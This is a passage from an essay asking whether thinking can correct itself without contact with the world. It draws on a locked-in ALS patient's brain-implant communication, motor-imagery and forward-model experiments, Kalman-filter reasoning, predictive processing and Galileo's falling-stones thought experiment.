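In January 2017, Birbaumer's group seemed to have refuted its own hypothesis. *Brain-Computer Interface-Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) reported on four ALS patients, two permanently in that state and two entering it. The researchers asked them yes-or-no questions and tried to read the answers from changes in blood oxygen in the brain, measured with near-infrared light. Many of the questions had known answers, such as the name of a patient's husband. About 70% of the answers were correct, according to the journal's press release, reprinted in PsyPost's *Brain-computer interface allows completely locked-in people to communicate* (2017). Birbaumer said there that the results "overturn my own theory".

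Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, where Birbaumer also worked, reanalysed the data and could not reproduce the result. The journal published his critique, *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, in April 2019. A whistleblower had also raised concerns with the university. The university and the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, Germany's main research funding body, each investigated and found the authors at fault in how they had collected, handled and analysed data. The university's commission, as quoted in Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*, cited selective use of data, missing data, failure to disclose data and scripts, and possible corruption of the data through incorrect analysis.

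The journal's editors retracted the paper on 16 December 2019 on grounds of scientific misconduct. They noted in *Retraction* (2019) that neither investigation had commented on the methodology behind the findings. The authors refused to sign the retraction, stood by their data and conclusions, and said they would challenge the investigators' reports in court.

Selective use of data is especially damaging to a figure like 70%, because guessing already gives 50%. If someone answered ten questions per session by tossing a coin and kept only the best quarter of the sessions, those sessions would average about 70% correct. The 2017 figure may not have come about this way. But a reader who doesn't know which sessions the authors left out can't tell whether 70% is better than chance, so the result shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

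### A patient who learned to control a tone

The best evidence against the extinction of thinking comes from a man born in 1985 and diagnosed with ALS in 2015. He communicated with an eye tracker until 2017, when he could no longer fix his gaze. His family then used a board of coloured letters to interpret his eye movements, and later a computer detected electrical signals from his eyes. The computer method stopped working in February 2019, and in March surgeons implanted two 64-electrode arrays in areas of his brain that control movement.

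Chaudhary and colleagues first asked him to answer questions by trying to move his eyes, as he had done before, but they found no usable signal. They then asked him to attempt or imagine movements of his hand, tongue and feet, again without consistent results. When somebody else moved his fingers, though, the cells near several electrodes changed their firing rate each time, so input from his body was still reaching his brain.

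On day 86 after the operation the researchers let him hear what his own brain cells were doing. The software scaled the firing rate of one or more channels to a number r between 0 and 1, and four times a second played him a tone with the frequency

120 + 360r Hz

He heard a high or low target tone and tried to match it. In a typical session he had to push r above 0.7, which gives 372 Hz, or below 0.3, which gives 228 Hz, and hold it there. The high tone then came to mean "yes" and the low tone "no". He changed the pitch on his first attempt and first matched a target on day 98. On day 106 he began to spell. A synthesised voice offered him groups of letters and then single letters, and he accepted or rejected each.

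In the training blocks just before spelling, he matched 4,936 of 5,700 targets, or 86.6%. This overstates his usual control, because the researchers generally went on to spelling only if he had reached about 80%. When he spelled intelligibly, he averaged about one character a minute. On day 247 he wrote, in German, "boys, it works so effortlessly", a sentence that would have taken about 37 minutes at that rate.

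| Days with experimental sessions, days 106 to 462 | Number |
|---|---|
| He spelled something intelligible | 44 |
| He tried to spell, but the result was not intelligible | 63 |
| He did not reach the level needed to try | 28 |
| Total | 135 |

He asked for socks at night, a head massage from his mother and beer through his feeding tube, and for his head to be raised when visitors came. He told his son he loved him. He also suggested improvements to the software, and wrote them in English because the two researchers concerned weren't native German speakers.

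Sentences are much stronger evidence than yes-or-no answers. The speller had 30 options, so someone choosing at random would produce a given five-letter word about once in 24 million attempts. On his first three days with it, the patient correctly spelled his own name, his wife's and his son's. The scoring was lenient, though. Three of the paper's authors judged which phrases were intelligible, and they accepted misspelled ones if the family or an experimenter could agree on the meaning. One such phrase was "wili ch tool balbum mal laut hoerenzn", a request to hear an album by the band Tool. Even so, chance and generous reading seem unlikely to have produced so many specific requests.

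Ujwal Chaudhary and Birbaumer co-wrote both this study and the retracted 2017 one, so a reader may reasonably want another group to repeat it. But unlike the 2017 study, this one came with its source data, and it reports the 91 days that produced nothing intelligible.

Those days also help show that silence is weak evidence that someone has stopped thinking. For 85 days after the operation, this man gave no usable answer, although he had electrodes in his brain and a team of specialists trying to reach him. If they had stopped then, he would have looked like another case of extinction. Even after the method worked, he produced no intelligible message on two days out of three, and it would be strange to conclude that he stopped thinking on each of those days and started again on the next good one. Silvoni and colleagues mention drowsiness, fatigue and a short attention span as possible causes.

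### What is left of the hypothesis

Silvoni and colleagues say that a single patient who learned to communicate through an interface only after entering the completely locked-in state would disprove the extinction hypothesis. They exclude people who can still move a little, such as a patient in a 2024 study who used an implant to produce speech but could move his eyes and neck.

The 2022 patient comes close to meeting this standard. He had used the same arrangement of letters before, but controlling a tone with his brain cells was new to him. It is less certain that he was completely locked in. After he could no longer use the eye-signal system, a statistical analysis still found a difference between his eye signals for "yes" and "no", so he may have kept slight control of his eyes. The difference showed up only over tens of trials and was useless for communication. Silvoni and colleagues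 say they also can't rule out that he changed the tone by imagining eye movements.

Another case is relevant but doesn't meet the standard. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* (2018) followed three late-stage ALS patients for 27 months as they used a system controlled by the brain's response to flickering green and blue lights. One patient became completely locked in during that time but still operated the system accurately and answered yes-or-no questions with it. Because the patient had learned the skill beforehand, a defender of the hypothesis could say that the continued effects of using it had preserved goal-directed thinking. Extinction would then be preventable, but we still wouldn't know what happens to patients without such a system.

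Silvoni and colleagues propose reformulating the hypothesis rather than rejecting it, in an argument they describe as speculative. In their version, the length of the paralysis and the lack of rewarding effects may not be enough to extinguish goal-directed thought, and the patient's social circumstances also matter. They note that this man had been completely paralysed for only about four months before the training worked, that a brain scan had shown no significant damage, and that he probably had good support from his family. They also suggest replacing "ideomotor" with "ideosensorimotor", since he learned by listening and without moving.

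These factors are sensible to consider, but they make the hypothesis harder to test. The original never specified how long extinction should take. If a patient is still thinking after four months, defenders can say that four months is too short. If another is still thinking after ten years, they can now attribute this to a devoted family. A version that predicted, for example, that patients without any working means of communication lose goal-directed thought within two years could be proved wrong. It would also help if other researchers tested the hypothesis, since Birbaumer is an author of the 2008 meta-analysis, the 2012 paper, the retracted study, the implant study and the reformulation.

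The evidence therefore goes against the strong form of the hypothesis, at least over a few months. On his second day of free spelling, this man thanked Birbaumer and his team. He had kept his memories and his grasp of language, and he still had things he wanted to say. There is no comparable evidence about people who have spent years in the state without communicating. We also cannot tell from his case whether thought could develop in someone who had never moved, because he had lived an ordinary life for about thirty years before he fell ill.

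### Keeping thought going and keeping it accurate

Even if the extinction hypothesis were true, it would not establish the strict claim. The hypothesis is about what keeps a person thinking, whereas the claim is about what lets a person discover that a thought is wrong. A gambler who taps the slot machine before each spin wins now and then, although tapping does nothing. The wins keep him tapping without correcting his belief that it works.

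In the training with tones, the patient could hear from the pitch how far he was from the target and in which direction, as a golfer can see from where the ball lands. In some sessions he also heard a short reward sound when he succeeded, which might have encouraged him to continue but didn't indicate what to change.

This part of the study gives the strict claim some support. Nobody can feel which of their brain cells are firing, so while the patient was imagining movements he had no way of knowing whether he was doing anything useful. He gained control only after the effects of his efforts came back to him as sound. To learn to control something outside your own mind, you probably do need to find out what your attempts do to it. (The researchers changed the task and the feedback together, so one patient can't show which of the two made the difference.)

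It also complicates the contrast between mental and external action. He didn't move a muscle, and what he did was mental by any ordinary standard, but it was also an external action because it changed a sound in the room. His learning depended on whether an effect came back to him, and a machine could supply that as well as a hand could.

None of this shows how accurate his other beliefs remained during the months when he could not communicate. Researchers could investigate that in a patient who regains communication by asking about events discussed at the bedside during the silence, and then about conclusions the patient had reached alone. Mistakes about the events would suggest that the patient had stopped taking in or remembering what people said. If the patient was right about the events but wrong in the conclusions, the likelier cause would be reasoning that nobody had been able to correct.

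## How does a mind form an expectation before anything happens?

Checking an idea against reality requires an expectation as well as a result. The golfer needs an idea of where the ball will land, and Le Verrier needed a longitude to send to Berlin. Psychologists and neuroscientists have a fairly detailed account of how people form expectations, which also explains why an imagined result is a poor test.

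### A small-scale model

The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by running a model of the world. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he divides prediction into three steps. An engineer designing a bridge, for example, first translates facts about the outside world into words, numbers or other symbols. She then reasons from these symbols to new ones. Finally, she translates the new symbols back, by building the bridge or by recognising that some event matches what she predicted. She learns something similar to what she would have learned by building bridges haphazardly and sending trains over them, but this method costs much less.

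Craik pointed out that machines can do this too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys and levers that added oscillations of different frequencies. The sum closely followed the rise and fall of the water at a given place, although the machine looked nothing like the sea. A model in Craik's sense only has to work the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. He suggested that patterns of nerve activity do the job of the pulleys, but admitted that the physiological evidence was "scanty".

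Only the third step brings the thinker back into contact with the world. Craik accepted that any model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates. A tide predictor, for example, has no pulley to represent a storm. Yet he also wrote that we can design a bridge in our minds and "know that it will bear a train". We can know this only if the model works for that kind of bridge, and people learned which kinds it works for from earlier bridges.

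Craik's theory allows for an internal check. If three patterns of nerve activity represent A = B, B = C and A ≠ C, they can't all stay active together, so a contradiction causes a clash. But Craik also noted that the nervous system's task is easier than a builder's, because it only has to produce patterns of activity, not objects that hold together. Someone can go on adding bricks to an imagined tower long after a real one would have fallen down. A plan can therefore pass this check and still be impossible to carry out.

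### Copying the command

The best evidence about how expectations arise comes from research on movement. A forward model, the M(x, a) of the comparison loop, takes the current state of the body and a motor command and predicts the resulting state and sensations. According to the standard theory, as summarised in *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* (Kilteni, Andersson and colleagues, 2018), when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called an efference copy, to the forward model. Feedback from the body is noisy and arrives late, so the brain combines it with the prediction to better estimate where the body is. The brain also uses the prediction to weaken sensations that the movement causes, which is why pressing one of your fingers with another feels weaker than the same press from somebody else.

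People who act have an advantage over bystanders in interpreting the result, because their brains have a record of the command that came before it, called the efference copy. This record can mislead, since a muscle doesn't always do what the brain commands.

To study how people correct their forward models, researchers have them reach for targets while a cursor on a screen moves at an angle to the hand's movement. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, 12 people practised with a 45° rotation for an hour a day over five days. They used a touchscreen to report where they were aiming. Subtracting the reported aim from the hand's actual direction gives the part of the correction they made unintentionally.

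| | End of day 1 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total correction | 44.8° | 44.7° |
| Deliberate change of aim | 28.1° | 30.7° |
| Unintended adaptation | 16.7° | 13.9° |

The unintended part could be a response to missing the target, or to the cursor not going where the forward model predicted. *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors* describes an experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer that separated the two. Soon after the rotation began, they told participants how to change their aim to compensate for it. If the cursor travels 45° anticlockwise of the hand, someone who aims 45° clockwise of the target will hit it, so there is no miss to correct. But the forward model predicted that the cursor would go where the person aimed, so there is still a prediction error of 45°. If that error drives adaptation, the hand should drift further clockwise, and after 10° of drift the cursor will land 10°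 clockwise of the target.

The participants did roughly this. They hit the target as soon as they used the strategy, but their misses gradually grew as their forward models adapted to the rotation. Izawa and Shadmehr (2011), in *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, likewise found that when people had good sensory feedback, sensory prediction errors drove their adaptation almost exclusively. As they adapted, these participants also changed their predictions about what their movements would do.

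*Prediction error in implicit adaptation during visually- and memory-guided reaching tasks* treats this account as well established, but the figures in the table are hard to reconcile with it. At the end of the first day, the cursor was landing almost exactly on the target, about 28° from where the participants said they were aiming. Despite this large prediction error, four more days of practice did not increase the unintended adaptation. Perhaps some of the adaptation fades between reaches, until the losses balance the gains. Or the miss, meaning the distance from the cursor to the target, may matter after all. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* describes a test. People who rely more on deliberate aiming should adapt less if the miss matters, because aiming removes it, but just as much if only the prediction error matters. The paper reports that strategy and unintended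 learning do compete, which suggests that the miss matters. But Mazzoni and Krakauer's result is hard to explain without prediction error, so both kinds of error may play a part.

### Imagining as prediction without movement

A forward model needs only a copy of the command, so it could in principle run when the muscles receive nothing. The philosopher Rick Grush built a theory of imagination on this idea, in which he calls the forward model an emulator. During a real movement, the emulator runs alongside the body. When someone imagines moving, the brain holds back the command from the muscles but still sends the copy to the emulator, which returns the sensations the movement would have produced.

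The Swedish neuroscientist Germund Hesslow proposed a similar theory in 2002. It assumes that the brain can activate its motor areas without causing movement, that it can activate its sensory areas without any outside stimulus, and that an action, real or simulated, can trigger the sensory activity that would normally follow it. Imagining reaching for a cup brings up the feel of the cup, which prompts an imagined sip, and so on. Hesslow thought ordinary learned associations could provide these links, so his theory didn't need a dedicated emulator. Grush objected to theories that treat imagining a movement as only running the motor areas, because a command to a muscle isn't a sensation and something has to convert one into the other. Hesslow's third assumption seems to meet that objection.

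On either theory, a golfer who imagines a swing makes one prediction and then counts it twice.

For a long time the evidence for these theories was indirect. Kilteni and colleagues note that imagined movements take about as long as real ones, and that harder ones take longer. They also note that imagining a movement raises the heart rate in proportion to the imagined effort and activates many of the same brain areas as making it. These findings show that people prepare imagined movements much as they prepare real ones, but not that they predict how the movements would feel. *Mental imagery of speech* cites more suggestive evidence. Electrical stimulation of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, can make people believe they have moved when they haven't. If this area estimates the sensations that a movement should cause, as the paper proposes, these people mistook expected sensations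 for real ones.

### The touch that felt weaker

Kilteni and colleagues tested the prediction of sensations directly, using the fact that a touch feels weaker when we produce it ourselves. If people predict the touch when they imagine pressing one finger against another, a real touch at that moment should also feel weaker.

Twelve volunteers rested their left hands palm up while a motorised probe pressed on the left index finger for three seconds. The force ranged from 1 to 3 newtons (a newton is roughly the weight of a small apple). In one condition the volunteers did nothing. In another they pressed their right index finger on a sensor just above the left one, and in a third they only imagined doing so. Afterwards they moved a slider to reproduce the force they had felt.

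| What the right finger did | Average force reproduced, hands together | Average force reproduced, hands 25 cm apart |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.09 N | 1.98 N |
| Pressed | 1.90 N | 1.94 N |
| Imagined pressing | 1.91 N | 2.06 N |

When their hands were together, people felt the touch as about 9% weaker while they imagined pressing, almost the same reduction as when they really pressed. Electrodes over a muscle that moves the right index finger recorded no more activity during imagining than at rest. The volunteers also knew that their pressing had no effect on the probe, so the prediction seems to have come from the forward model and not from their beliefs about the apparatus.

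The right-hand column comes from a second group of 12. At 25 cm, a press of the right finger can't plausibly touch the left one, so the forward model should predict no touch. Neither pressing nor imagining made a reliable difference. This control matters because volunteers in both groups wore a blindfold only when imagining. If the blindfold or the effort of imagining had dulled the sense of touch, it should have done so at 25 cm as well. In a third experiment, imagining the press five seconds before the touch had no significant effect.

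Groups of 12 are too small for this evidence to be "conclusive", as the paper calls it, and the estimated reduction could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.33 newtons. *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement elicit the moving rubber hand illusion*, a later study that used a different method, supports the same conclusion. Some participants who imagined moving a finger felt that they were controlling a rubber hand as its finger moved in time with the imagined movement. They would probably not have felt this unless the movement they saw had matched one they had predicted.

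The volunteers felt a real touch as weaker because of a movement they had only imagined. Expectations therefore partly shape what a person experiences, even when the input comes from outside. This complicates the comparison loop, in which the result y is supposed to come from outside and be independent of the model.

Kilteni and colleagues also suggest that mental practice could improve a forward model, which might use the gap between the predicted and the desired outcome as an error signal. It seems doubtful that this gap could correct the model, because it is a reason to change the plan and doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

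### How uncertainty grows when nobody looks

*Thinking as the control of imagination* (Pezzulo and Castelfranchi, 2009) describes a driver who tries to hold 120 km/h by watching the speedometer. If the driver's eyes are closed, the driver can only imagine the needle and respond to that. The driver can do this for a while, but should become less and less sure of the speed.

Engineers have a standard method for working out how much less sure, the Kalman filter, which Grush used in his theory. It keeps an estimate m and a variance P. The variance measures uncertainty, and its square root is the typical size of the error. When a measurement y with variance R arrives, the filter moves the estimate by a share K of the prediction error:

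K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = m + K(y − m)

new variance = (1 − K)P

Suppose a rower in fog thinks a drifting boat is 10 m away, with a variance of 4, so the typical error is 2 m. The fog thins for a moment and the boat appears to be 12 m away, also with a variance of 4. Then K is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5, and the new estimate is 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 m. The new variance is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The golfer also corrected half of the error each time, but that share was arbitrary, while K depends on how reliable the estimate and the measurement are.

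Suppose instead that the fog stays thick and the rower can only imagine where the boat has gone. Each minute of random drift adds 1 to the variance of the rower's estimate. After five minutes, the variance has risen from 4 to 9 and the typical error from 2 m to 3 m. A glimpse every minute would have reduced the error.

| Minutes | Variance with imagining only | Variance with a glimpse each minute |
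|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.57 |

The rower could make a worse mistake by treating imagined glimpses as real ones. Each would show the boat at 10 m, because that is where the rower thinks it is. If we ignore drift, the formula would reduce the variance from 4 to 2 after one imagined glimpse and to about 0.36 after ten. The rower would become much more certain of the distance without having learned anything about it. Grush's version avoids this by setting K to zero during imagining, so no measurement, real or imagined, changes the estimate.

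The rise from 4 to 9 depends on the assumption that the boat only drifts. Some quantities become easier to predict with time. If each hour a thermostat halves the difference between a room's temperature and 20 °C, and random disturbances add 1 to the variance, an initial variance of 4 falls to 2 after one hour and to about 1.3 after five. Someone who knows how the heating works can rightly become more certain by reasoning alone. If the thermostat has broken, the calculation still gives 1.3, and they would have to measure the room's temperature to discover the fault.

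The filter's variance has the same weakness even when measurements arrive, because the formula for it doesn't contain y. The rower would end up with a variance of 2 whether the boat appeared at 12 m or at 25 m. To test the model, the rower has to check whether the prediction error is larger than expected. The error's expected variance is P + R, or 8, so a typical error is about 2.8 m. An error of 2 m is unremarkable, but an error of 15 m is more than five times the typical size and suggests that something is wrong with the model, or perhaps that the rower is seeing a different boat.

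### Predictive processing

Some researchers think the brain does little but predict, constantly trying to match incoming signals with its expectations. This view is known as predictive processing. In *Whatever next?*, Clark (2013) describes a hierarchy in which higher levels send predictions to lower ones, and the brain works to minimise the errors between predictions and signals. He presents this as a single account of perception and action.

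You can reduce a prediction error in two ways. If you expect a room to be at 20 °C and it is at 17 °C, you can revise the expectation or turn on the heating. Perception works in the first way and action in the second. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already raised. At first this prediction is false, but the arm rises until the prediction comes true.

If this is right, it is a problem for the strict claim. Someone who turns on the heating removes the error without finding out why the expectation was wrong. To test an expectation by acting, a thinker has to act in a way that could show it to be wrong.

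### An action with nothing to feel

Predictive processing explains bodily action by its effect on the senses. Mental arithmetic has no such effect, which is why Metzinger finds no obvious place in the theory for mental action. The brain also has no sense organs for the state of its own calculations, as it does for the position of an arm. So it is unclear what prediction error the thinker is reducing, or how the brain detects that the error is gone.

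Metzinger tentatively suggests that mind wandering supplies a constant stream of possible thoughts, and that mental action consists in taking hold of one and steering it. He compares us to people whose bodies twitch involuntarily for a third to half of the day, but who can sometimes turn a twitch into a deliberate movement. In the brain, this steering would mean controlling how strongly different regions influence one another. The thinker predicts a gain in knowledge. Metzinger thinks a conscious model of oneself as a knower may help with the control, but he allows that it could be a by-product with no effect. He also worries that his account puts a second, smaller agent inside the head whose own behaviour would need explaining, and he considers whether science will have to abandon the concept of mental action.

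The reply that fits most easily into predictive processing treats mental action as control of attention. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy suggests that when people decide to attend to something, they act on how precise they expect its signals to be. In the rower's case this means changing R, the variance of the glimpse. If looking harder reduces R from 4 to 1, K rises to 0.8, the estimate moves to 11.6 m and its variance falls to 0.8. Metzinger accepts the general idea but insists that the thinker changes only an internal model, even when attending to an object in plain view. That may be true of the action, but the 12 m still comes from the boat. If the rower expects a sharper view but doesn't get one, the estimate moves just as far and the confidence is misplaced. This reply also explains arithmetic less well, because there is no incoming signal to attend to.

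Another reply, proposed by Pezzulo and Castelfranchi, is that thinking consists essentially in controlling mental simulations, as movement controls real states. The driver with closed eyes still has a gap to reduce between the goal and the needle, but the needle is imaginary. Mental action therefore has an error to correct, but that error is the distance between a goal and a simulation, so the driver can reduce it to zero while the real car does 140.

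Giovanni Pezzulo also replied directly to Metzinger in *Commentary: The Problem of Mental Action* (2018), which treats mental actions like any other action taken to find something out. His example is a person leaving a rented apartment who has to lock the keys inside. The person can close the door at once, or first check for forgotten items by going through the luggage mentally or walking through all the rooms again. The mental check is usually quicker than the walk but more likely to miss something.

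Suppose there is a 10% chance of having left something behind, and that getting it back would take an hour. Suppose also that the mental check takes a minute and catches half of such mistakes, while the walk takes five minutes and catches them all.

| Choice | Expected cost at a 10% risk | Expected cost at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Close the door at once | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Check mentally, then close | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |
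| Walk through the rooms | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The mental check is the best choice at the lower risk, and the walk is the best choice at the higher one. This explains when it makes sense to think instead of looking, which was Pezzulo's question. It doesn't fully answer Metzinger's question, because the person needs a way to tell what the mental check has changed. Pezzulo says a complete theory would have to give the thinker a model of its own beliefs and of how mental actions change them.

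Such a model could be wrong too. Pezzulo suggests that mental actions can usefully change how confident a person is before a difficult choice. But Metzinger points out that epileptic seizures and electrical stimulation of the insula, a region deep in the brain, can make people feel certain when they have learned nothing. After the mental check, someone at the apartment door may feel sure they have everything even though their phone charger is still plugged in behind the bed.

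## Can simulation teach a thinker anything new about the world?

Someone who mentally goes through their luggage at the apartment door may well remember the phone charger behind the bed. They have learned something useful without looking at anything. Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), calls this learning by thinking and describes it as a paradox, because the thinker has received no new information yet can now answer a question they couldn't answer a minute earlier.

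Her solution is that a mind can hold information in a form it can't use. You may know that today is Wednesday and that you can't park in a certain car park on Wednesdays, and still drive there because you haven't put the two facts together. Sometimes changing the format is enough to make the information usable. XLVII and XIX are the same numbers as 47 and 19, but most people would have to convert them before multiplying them.

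Lombrozo, in *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life*, describes an experiment in which two groups of people studied the same eight robots, four each of two kinds. Body shape sorted six of the eight correctly, and foot shape sorted all of them. People who had to explain why each robot belonged to its kind were more likely to notice the feet, although nobody told them whether their explanations were right. Explaining may have worked partly by making them look harder at the robots, which would bring in external input. But when a set of examples contained no broad pattern, people who had to explain them learned less than people who didn't.

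Lombrozo concedes that conclusions reached this way are not guaranteed to be true. She expects them to be somewhat reliable because evolution, experience or a designer has shaped the processes behind them. If so, their reliability comes from earlier contact with the world. She adds that even a false explanation can be useful, and cites schoolchildren who learned more about blood circulation when they explained a text to themselves, often wrongly. But the children had an accurate text in front of them that conflicted with their mistakes.

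### Tilting an imaginary glass

In 1999, Daniel Schwartz and John Black asked people which of two glasses would spill first if both were tipped slowly at the same rate. The glasses were equally tall and held water to the same height, but one was wide and the other narrow. With cylindrical glasses, only 18.8% correctly said that the narrow one has to tilt further before it spills. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have been right about a third of the time, so most participants seem to have held a mistaken belief about tilting glasses rather than no belief at all.

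Schwartz and Black then asked people to close their eyes and tilt each glass until the imaginary water reached the rim. Everyone tilted the narrow glass further.

The geometry shows why they were right. Let H be the height of the glass, h the height of the water and w the width of the glass. As the glass tilts by an angle θ, the surface of the water stays level, so it slopes relative to the glass. It pivots about its midpoint and climbs the lower side by (w/2) tan θ. The water spills when this climb equals the gap between the water and the rim, H − h, which gives

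tan θ = 2(H − h) / w

The wider the glass, the more the water climbs for a given tilt. The formula holds for glasses at least half full, because the water in an emptier glass uncovers part of the bottom before it spills.

| Water level in a glass 10 cm tall | Spilling angle, 10 cm wide | Spilling angle, 5 cm wide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 45° | 63° |
| 8 cm | 22° | 39° |

The people with their eyes closed may not have been relying only on what was in their heads. Hegarty, in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (2004), reports that they could no longer do the task when they lay down and held the glass sideways. The glass was in the same position relative to their bodies, but gravity pulled on it from a different direction. So the feel of the glass in their hands, which is external input, probably contributed. But people who only visualised the tilt, with no glass and no movement, also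 did better than they had when answering in words, so at least part of the improvement came from stored knowledge. One likely source of that knowledge is the forward model, whose contents a person can't simply put into words.

The 100% figure refers only to which glass people tilted further. Almost all of them adjusted the angle when they opened their eyes, so they judged their first angle to be somewhat off. Hegarty also notes that what people said was not systematically related to how they tilted. Someone who tries both methods may therefore get two conflicting answers, and nothing about the imagined tilt shows that it is the correct one.

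Experience with similar tasks helps somewhat in deciding which answer to trust. People make striking errors when they draw the path of a weight cut loose from a pendulum, but *Tangled Physics* (2024) cites later work in which they were much more accurate at moving a cup to catch it. The paper's new experiments count against the conclusion, drawn by some researchers, that people's physical intuitions are good and the early tests were too artificial. Participants saw photographs or videos of pairs of simple knots and judged which knot would take more force to undo. In both formats they failed to detect even very large differences in strength, though most had presumably been tying knots since childhood.

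### What produced the answer, and what justifies it?

Aronowitz and Lombrozo use the water problem to argue that simulation is a way of learning distinct from observation and inference. Observation provides new evidence from the thing in question, while an imagined tilt shows only what the thinker's model predicts. In inference, the thinker accepts a conclusion because certain premises seem to support it, but someone who has just imagined tilting two glasses can't say what her premises were. She may not even know whether the answer came from her sense of movement or from a mental picture.

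She therefore doesn't know which features of the glasses or of her own thinking produced the output (the attribution question), or what justifies it (the warrant question).

One could object that simulation is just observation followed by inference. The woman observes that the wide glass spills first in her model, and infers that it will in reality because the model is reliable. Aronowitz and Lombrozo reply that this demands too much, since people seldom know what makes such a model reliable. That seems right as a description of what people do. But anyone who wants to know how far to trust an imagined result has to ask whether the model is reliable about this kind of thing, and they can't find that out by running it again.

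Running the simulation again does help with attribution. The woman can, in effect, intervene on her own model by imagining the glasses nearly full, then nearly empty, then very unequal in width. If the wide glass spills first every time, she has learned that the order doesn't depend on the water level, at least in her model. But a model that was wrong about water could produce equally consistent results. Aronowitz and Lombrozo suggest pouring real liquids as one of the next steps, which addresses warrant.

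Their example from physics shows that simulation can change what existing evidence means. The Bose–Hubbard model describes how certain particles behave in a lattice. An experiment in Munich in 2001 seemed to fit the model, and one in Zurich in 2004 seemed not to. Another group then simulated the model on a computer and found that it did imply the Zurich results. In the notation of the comparison loop, the physicists had the right y and the wrong M(x, a). They had misjudged what their own theory predicted, and a simulation could correct that because the question was about the theory. But without the two experiments, they would have had nothing to compare the prediction with.

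### Galileo's two stones

Thought experiments are the most ambitious use of simulation, because scientists have drawn conclusions about nature from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, the central question is how we can learn about reality just by thinking, and where any new information would come from. The standard example comes from Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638), and runs as follows:

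1. Suppose, as Aristotle's followers did, that heavier bodies naturally fall faster. A large stone falls at a speed of 8, say, and a small one at a speed of 4.
2. Tie the stones together. The small one should hold the large one back and the large one should pull the small one along, so the pair should fall at a speed between 4 and 8.
3. But the pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so it should fall faster than 8.
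4. It can't do both, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

Galileo concluded that large and small bodies of the same material fall at the same speed. A simpler case makes this plausible. If you tie two identical stones together, neither should slow down or speed up the other, so the pair should fall as fast as one stone, although it weighs twice as much.

Galileo's argument about falling bodies proves less than people sometimes claim, because it doesn't rule out that different materials fall at different speeds. Suppose that lead falls at speed 8 and wood at speed 4, whatever the size of the piece. A lump of lead tied to a block of wood might then fall at speed 6 without contradiction, because speed depends on material, not weight. Ruling this out requires dropping different materials and comparing how they fall. The most precise test so far is probably that of the MICROSCOPE satellite,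 whose team reported in 2022 that platinum and titanium alloys fall at the same rate to within a few parts in 10¹⁵.

The second step can also fail. If you put one paper coffee filter inside another and drop them, the pair falls faster than either would alone, because it has twice the weight and meets about the same air resistance. Galileo's argument works for bodies falling in a vacuum, where the pair would fall no faster than a single filter, but he couldn't have got this fact about vacuums from the contradiction.

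Philosophers disagree about what kind of thinking this is, and their answers imply different ways of checking it. John Norton holds that a thought experiment is an argument disguised by picturesque details. If he is right, we should write out its assumptions, as in the numbered list, and examine each one. We can check in our heads whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but we usually have to check the assumptions themselves against the world, as the coffee filters show.

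James Robert Brown thinks that in a few cases, including Galileo's, the thinker grasps a law of nature directly, much as the eye sees an object. This would be a serious problem for the strict claim, since a mental action could then give someone access to reality without the senses. But Brown accepts that such insights can be mistaken, and a mistaken one may feel just as clear. Norton points out that thought experiments can support opposite conclusions, so a thinker faced with two that conflict would need another way to tell which is the real insight.

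Tamar Gendler's view lies between these. An Aristotelian could try to escape the contradiction by saying that the speed depends on whether the tied stones count as one body or two. Hardly anyone would believe this, because we all know from handling things that tightening a string doesn't turn two objects into a different kind of thing. Few people have put that knowledge into words, so an ordinary argument might not draw on it. In a passage that Lombrozo quotes, Gendler says such information was in some sense "there all along". On this account, a thought experiment is only as reliable as the experience behind it, so thought experiments should work well for stones and badly for atoms, which nobody has handled.

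Gendler seems to best describe how people come to accept Galileo's conclusion. Norton's method is more useful for checking that conclusion, because it shows which assumption to test.

### Intuitions that contradict each other

Galileo's argument sets one belief against another, and psychologists have tested whether ordinary people can learn this way. Bascandziev (2020), in *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, gave 575 American adults a set of problems about moving objects. In one, a mechanical claw on the ceiling of a train moving at 100 miles an hour drops a ball. Many people say the ball lands behind the claw rather than directly below it. They seem to think that a moving object carries a force that drains away once nothing is pushing it, an idea called impetus theory.

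You can test this answer without a train. A ball takes about 0.64 seconds to fall two metres, and in that time the train travels nearly 29 metres. If the ball lost its forward speed as soon as the claw let go, it would hit the rear wall of the carriage before it reached the floor. Anyone who has dropped a pen on a train knows that this doesn't happen. (Someone who believes in impetus can reply that the speed drains away slowly, so this counts only against the crudest version.)

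Bascandziev's participants first answered four problems like the one about the ball. They then answered four about what they would feel on a steadily moving vehicle or on the spinning Earth, such as whether they would have to brace against a push from the front. Finally, they answered the first four again.

| | Correct answers, by problem | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects dropped or launched from a vehicle | 59%, 67%, 49%, 56% | 3.43 |
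| Forces on a body aboard a moving vehicle | 67%, 85%, 86%, 90% | 3.88 |

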